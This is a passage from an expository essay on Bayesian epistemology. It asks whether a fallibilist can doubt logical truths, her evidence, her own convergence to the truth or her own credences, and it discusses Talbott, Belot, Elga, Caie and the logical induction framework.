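2. Every logical truth has a credence of 1.
3. If two statements cannot both be true, the credence that one of them is true is the sum of their separate credences.

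The second law rules out universal doubt directly. "Either it will rain or it won't" is a logical truth, so she has to be certain of it. The usual argument for this law is about betting. If she gives the sentence a credence of 0.99 and treats her credences as fair prices, she will sell for 99p a ticket that pays £1 whether or not it rains, and so lose a penny.

Learning brings in certainty too. A Bayesian is someone whose credences obey the laws of probability and who responds to evidence by conditioning. When she learns E, her new credence in any statement A is

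P(A and E) / P(E),

where P stands for her old credences. If A is E itself, the answer is 1, and conditioning can never bring it down again. Once "not E" has a credence of 0, so does "not E, and F" for any F she might learn later. Suppose a birdwatcher conditions on having seen a goldfinch at noon. Even if she finds out that evening that she was wearing the wrong glasses, she has to stay certain about the goldfinch.

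The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for uncertain evidence that avoids this. Suppose the light was poor, and the glimpse raised her credence in a goldfinch to only 0.8. She thinks there is a 90% chance of thistles nearby if the bird was a goldfinch and a 30% chance if it wasn't. Her new credence in thistles is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Later evidence can lower the 0.8, but the rule does not determine its initial value, so she has to judge that herself.

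So a fallibilist need not be certain of her evidence. Uncertainty about logical truths is harder to allow, because the second law applies to all of them, including those too long for anyone to check. The laws of probability describe someone who recognises every logical truth, whereas people can miss some.

### People who know that they miscalculate

In *A non-probabilist principle of higher-order reasoning*, Talbott (2015) gives an example in which these laws favour the wrong person. Ian wonders what the trillionth decimal digit of π is. He has read that each digit turns up about a tenth of the time, so he gives each a credence of 0.1. His friend Dewey is certain, on a hunch, that the digit is 2.

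The digit is 2, which follows from the axioms of mathematics. Anyone who is certain of the axioms and obeys the laws of probability must therefore be certain that it is 2. By that standard, Dewey's credence is right and Ian's is wrong. Talbott thinks any acceptable standard for human beings must reverse this verdict, and that Dewey should lower his credence from 1 to 0.1 when he notices he is relying on a hunch. Talbott calls this certainty-reducing reasoning, and no form of conditioning permits it.

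He proposes instead that people should match their confidence in a belief to the success rate they expect from the method they used to reach it, with that method described as specifically as they have reason to describe it. For example, David works out an 18% tip in his head, gets $4.59, and is 99% confident. But he knows that only 95% of his sums of this kind have been right, so he should lower his confidence to 95%. If he also checked the sum on a calculator, and sums he has checked this way are right 99% of the time, he can stay at 99%.

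Talbott applies this to philosophers by imagining one who publishes 1,000 claims on Monday and attributes them all to an infallible faculty of insight. On Tuesday he admits some mistakes, says he has now found the faculty that really is infallible, and reissues 900 of the claims. He does the same on Wednesday with 800 claims and on Thursday with 700. By Thursday he is not justified in being certain, even if he is right this time. Talbott thinks the history of epistemology has been similar. Since most exceptionless principles proposed by philosophers have failed, he gives his own principle a credence below one half.

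This is a real self-application, and it went against the theory. But the result depends on what we compare the principle with. It looks as if it will probably fail if we group it with exceptionless principles of epistemology, but it looks fairly safe if we group it with advice to check one's track record. Talbott lets the person assessing herself judge which comparison to use. He can also keep using the principle at a credence of 0.4, because he may think it better than every rival he knows of.

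Ian's credences then violate the laws of probability, so he is no longer protected against sure losses. Somebody who has computed the digits of π could sell him bets that he is bound to lose. Talbott accepts this and advises Ian not to bet with people who know more than he does. That seems a fair answer about the trillionth digit, but it is less convincing for "either it will rain or it won't", where anyone could make a small, certain profit from him. Talbott would still put that credence slightly below 1. Able philosophers have proposed exceptions to the law of excluded middle to deal with the liar paradox, and someone who gave their theories a credence of 0 would have no reason to read them.

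Other philosophers have tried to keep more of the Bayesian theory. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* explores treating a person's reasoning as one more instrument, like a thermometer, but concludes that this approach cannot coherently allow rational uncertainty about what rationality requires. Skipper, in *Does Rationality Demand Higher-Order Certainty?*, argues that people should always be certain about what they ought to believe, since otherwise they may hold beliefs they suspect are irrational. Christensen was willing to accept this consequence in cases like that of Chen, who had good reason to distrust her own logic.

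### A coin that may have jammed

Even a Bayesian who is certain only of logical truths and her evidence has to be very sure of something else, which is that her own opinions will end up at the truth. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that this is a kind of compulsory arrogance. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

Suppose a machine tosses a coin forever while Nadia watches. She wants to know whether, from some toss on, the coin will land heads every time. No finite record settles this, because whatever the coin has done so far, it could land heads every time from now on or keep landing tails now and then.

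Nadia thinks the machine is as likely to be faulty as to be fair and stay fair. A faulty machine works like a fair one until it jams, and then produces only heads. It has a one in ten chance of jamming before each toss. After 20 tosses, the last of them tails, her credence that the machine is faulty is 0.11, since a faulty one would probably have jammed by now. Ten heads in a row raise her credence to 0.96. A tail then lowers it to 0.04, and twelve more heads raise it to 0.97.

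A demon could keep this up for ever by producing heads until Nadia's credence passes one half, then a single tail, then heads again. The record would contain infinitely many tails, so the coin would never settle into heads, but she would repeatedly come to think it had.

She has to be certain that this will not happen. According to the convergence theorems of probability theory, a Bayesian gives a credence of 1 to the claim that her credence in a hypothesis of this kind will approach 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The reason is roughly that if she expected endless swings, she could expect to make unlimited money by buying bets on the hypothesis when her credence was low and selling them when it was high, even though she considers each bet fair. We can also see this directly in Nadia's case. For her to be misled after 1,000 tosses, the coin would have to land heads about 155 times in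 a row, and the runs would have to keep growing with the record, which does not happen with a fair coin.

Belot grants that every method fails on some records here, Bayesian or not. He objects that Nadia is not allowed to admit any chance of failing, even though the records that defeat her are in one sense typical. We can explain this sense with a game in which two players build an infinite record by taking turns to add a block of tosses of any finite length. A set of records is typical if the player who moves second can force the record into it, whatever the first player does. The second player can fool Nadia by adding, on each turn, enough heads to lift her credence above one half, and then a tail.

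This works against anyone who is open-minded, by which Belot means that whatever she has seen so far, some further data would bring her credence to one half or more and other data would bring it below one half. Being closed-minded hardly seems better. A physicist who wonders whether a chaotic-looking system is really periodic should not have to let a finite stretch of data settle the question for ever. Belot also has an example that applies to every Bayesian, open-minded or not. A forecaster gives a probability of snow each day, and it snows exactly when she has put the chance below 50%. Her forecasts will be badly wrong both on the days when it snows and on the days when it doesn't. Records on which a forecaster fails in this way are typical too, and she has to be certain that she will not see one.

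(A credence of 1 does not quite mean that error is impossible here. Every particular infinite record of a fair coin has a probability of 0, and one of them will come up. Nadia can therefore agree that the demon's record is possible. But she would still bet any sum against it.)

### Whether typical means likely

The weakest part of Belot's argument is the step from "typical" to "deserves some credence". Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, show that this kind of size matches probability badly. Almost everyone expects a fair coin to land heads about half the time in the long run. In the game, though, the second player can add enough heads to make the record 99% heads, then enough tails to make it 99% tails, then do the same at 99.9%, and so on. So in a typical record, the share of heads swings forever between nearly 0 and nearly 1. A person who gave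 typical records some credence would have to give some to these swings, and a person who gave no credence to any set of untypical records would have to be certain that the swings would happen, which is a much stranger dogma than Nadia's.

Zaffora Blando's *Pride and Probability* quotes a more general objection that the philosopher Simon Huttegger made in 2015. This notion of size comes from topology, a branch of mathematics about closeness and limits, whereas probability is about rational degrees of belief, and Huttegger sees no reason for one to constrain the other. Belot's supporters can reply that topological size at least does not depend on anybody's opinions, while "Nadia will almost surely succeed" is only Nadia's opinion.

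*Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (2019) objects that Cisewski and colleagues attribute to Belot conditions he does not accept. He needs only the weaker claim that Nadia *may* give a little credence to being fooled forever, and the convergence theorem rules out even that.

Suppose she tries, by reserving 1% of her credence for the exact record that the demon would use against her. If that record comes up, she will recognise it after a while, and since it contains infinitely many tails, she will correctly conclude that the coin never settles into heads. That record no longer fools her, so the demon needs a different one, aimed at her new credences, and she gives that one no credence. She can take any particular way of being fooled seriously, but by doing so she stops it from fooling her. She can't express the suspicion that she will fail in some way she has not thought of, which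 is the kind of doubt a fallibilist most wants to keep.

Several philosophers have changed the theory to allow for self-doubt. In *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, Weatherson (2016) thinks that Belot's argument works against people with exact credences but does not neatly extend to people with imprecise ones. We can represent an imprecise person by a set of probability functions, so that her credence in rain might range from 0.2 to 0.6. Each function assigns zero probability to its own failure but can assign a positive probability to the failure of others, so the person need not be certain that her opinions will settle. But she then has no single number to act on, and if the set is wide enough, the evidence may never narrow it.

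Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, gives up countable additivity instead. This stronger version of the third law also requires the probabilities of an infinite list of separate possibilities to add up, and the convergence theorem depends on it. Cisewski and colleagues explain his example with a coin that switches its bias once, either from 90% heads to 10% or the other way round. The agent gives a credence of 0 to the switch coming after any particular toss, yet she is certain that it will come after some toss. When she sees about 90% heads, she therefore concludes that the long-run rate will be 10%. But if it really is 10%, the record will eventually show about 10% heads, and she will then become confident that the long-run rate is 90%.

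Elga counts this agent as humble, because her opinions are heading for a falsehood and her theory does not stop her from thinking so. Cisewski and colleagues disagree, because after every toss she is certain that the switch is still to come, and so is practically certain that she has the right answer. Gong and colleagues call credences of this kind deceptive and deny that they are modest. This criticism seems right, since a person who is always sure of herself and ends up wrong does not sound humble. But Elga has shown that someone can accept the three laws without having the certainty Belot dislikes.

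Huttegger's later proposal, in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022), keeps the laws but models an infinite record differently. He uses mathematics with infinitely large and infinitely small numbers, so that a record can be infinitely long and still have a last toss. No amount of finite evidence bears on whether that toss lands heads, so Nadia's credence that she will never find out can be well above zero. She can still expect to learn the long-run share of heads, because finite evidence approximates it ever more closely. She therefore expects, sensibly, to reach the truth only where she thinks finite evidence is enough. But the original theorem still holds for ordinary infinite records, as Huttegger says, so the reply works only for someone who accepts his version as a better statement of the worry.

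Cisewski and colleagues keep ordinary Bayesian theory and suggest a different test of modesty. Shared evidence should bring a modest person's credences into agreement with those of people who started with other views. This is a good test for dogmatism, but it addresses a somewhat different question, because people can agree and all be wrong.

This problem does not arise for many everyday questions. Zaffora Blando shows that if Nadia rules out no finite record in advance, she reaches the truth on *every* infinite record when finite data settle the answer, such as whether the first hundred patients recovered, or steadily approximate it, such as the value of a temperature. Failure can be typical only for more complicated questions. Zaffora Blando also notes that nobody can be open-minded about everything in Belot's sense, so he cannot fairly demand it for every question.

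### "My credence in this sentence is below one half"

A Bayesian can also get into trouble over her present credences. Consider this sentence:

H: Nadia's credence in H is below one half.

Suppose that Nadia always knows exactly what her credences are.

1. If her credence in H is below one half, say 0.3, then H is true. She knows that it is 0.3, so she can see that H is true and should raise it to 1.
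2. If her credence in H is one half or more, then H is false. She knows this too, so she should lower it to 0.

Whatever credence Nadia has in H, she has a conclusive reason to change it, and the change gives her a conclusive reason to change it back. Other people don't have this problem, because once they know Nadia's credence, they know whether H is true. So H, unlike the liar sentence, is not paradoxical in itself.

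Caie (2011), in *Paradox and Belief*, argues that paradoxes of this sort show that some very plausible principles of rationality are inconsistent, given classical logic. He thinks that people who have already given up classical logic because of the liar paradox should respond the same way here. They could say, for example, that "either Nadia's credence in H is below one half or it isn't" is an exception to the law of excluded middle. This keeps the principles but requires a strange view of Nadia's mind.

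In 2013 Caie drew a different conclusion, that accuracy and coherence can conflict. The believer's Brier score here is the sum of her penalties for H and for "not H". If she is coherent and gives H a credence of x, she gives "not H" a credence of 1 − x. When x is at least ½, H is false and her total penalty is 2x². When x is smaller, H is true and the penalty is 2(1 − x)². The lowest penalty she can get while coherent is therefore 0.5, at x = ½. She does better with incoherent credences that add up to 1.5. If she gives H a credence of ½ and "not H" a credence of 1, then H is false and her penalty is only 0.25 + 0 = 0.25.

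Normally nobody can guarantee an improvement in her accuracy by becoming incoherent. But that result compares credences while holding the facts fixed, and here the facts change with the credence. A critic can object that Nadia is choosing a belief in order to arrange the facts, when accurate beliefs are supposed to fit them. The winning combination of credences is also hard to make sense of, because she is certain that H is false and still gives it an even chance.

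A simpler way out for a fallibilist is to deny that people know their own credences exactly. If Nadia's credence is close to one half, she may be unable to tell whether it is slightly above or slightly below. Suppose she thinks these equally likely. Then she should think H as likely to be true as false, so her evidence supports a credence of about one half, and she has no reason to change it. People also struggle to put exact numbers on their confidence in other propositions, so this reply is not ad hoc.

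### Credences as prices in a market

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proved that a computable method can handle such sentences in much this way. They wanted a theory of credences for people like Ian, who have to form opinions about mathematical questions before anyone has answered them.

They treated a credence as a price. A credence of 0.7 in a sentence means a ticket paying £1 if the sentence is true costs 70p today. Each day a program proves more theorems, and the prices change. Traders, which are also computer programs, buy and sell the tickets. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay within a fixed amount. A logical inductor is a method of setting prices that no reasonably fast trader can exploit.

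This requirement is much weaker than coherence. The inductor can price a theorem below £1 today, as long as no fast trader could make unlimited money from mistakes of that kind. If no fast trader can find a pattern in the remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is 2" settles near 10p, which is Ian's answer.

For the self-referential case, take a new sentence each day:

Hₙ: On day n, the price of Hₙ is below 50p.

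Suppose the price were noticeably below 50p, say under 49p, on infinitely many days. Hₙ is true on each of those days, so a trader who bought on them would gain at least 51p a ticket, and the total profit would grow without limit. If the price were noticeably above 50p on infinitely many days, a trader could profit in the same way by selling. Since no fast trader can exploit the inductor, the price has to settle at 50p. If the sentence used 80p instead, the price would settle at 80p.

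Each day the price is either slightly below 50p or it isn't, so Hₙ is true or false, and once somebody has computed that day's prices, the price of the ticket moves towards £1 or £0. A trader would like to know in advance which side of the line the price will fall on. But a very small change in price can make only a small change in how much a trader buys or sells, so no trader can buy eagerly just below 50p and refuse to buy at exactly 50p. The proof needs this restriction because without it there might be no prices that satisfy every trader, just as no credence satisfied the version of Nadia who knew her own mind perfectly.

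Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that the inductor comes to trust its later prices. Roughly, its credence today in a sentence, conditional on that sentence costing more than 80p on some later day, is at least about 0.8. This too holds only with a blurred cut-off. With a sharp cut-off, H would be a counterexample, since supposing that its price will be 50p or more amounts to supposing that it is false.

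Such trust would mean little by itself, since Lewis's crystal gazer also trusts her ball. The inductor has also achieved something independent of its trust, since no fast trader can beat it, but this holds only in the limit. The theorem sets no date by which the prices must be good, and an inductor could begin with a billion days of absurd prices. The method Garrabrant and colleagues constructed is also far too slow to use.

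The proof assumes that the mathematical axioms behind the theorems are consistent. The inductor can be unsure on any particular day whether a statement follows from them, but its credence in every statement that does follow approaches 1. So it can doubt its own calculations, and even its own prices, but in the long run it cannot doubt the axioms. A fallibilist may want to be able to doubt them, because axioms can turn out to be inconsistent, as Frege's did.
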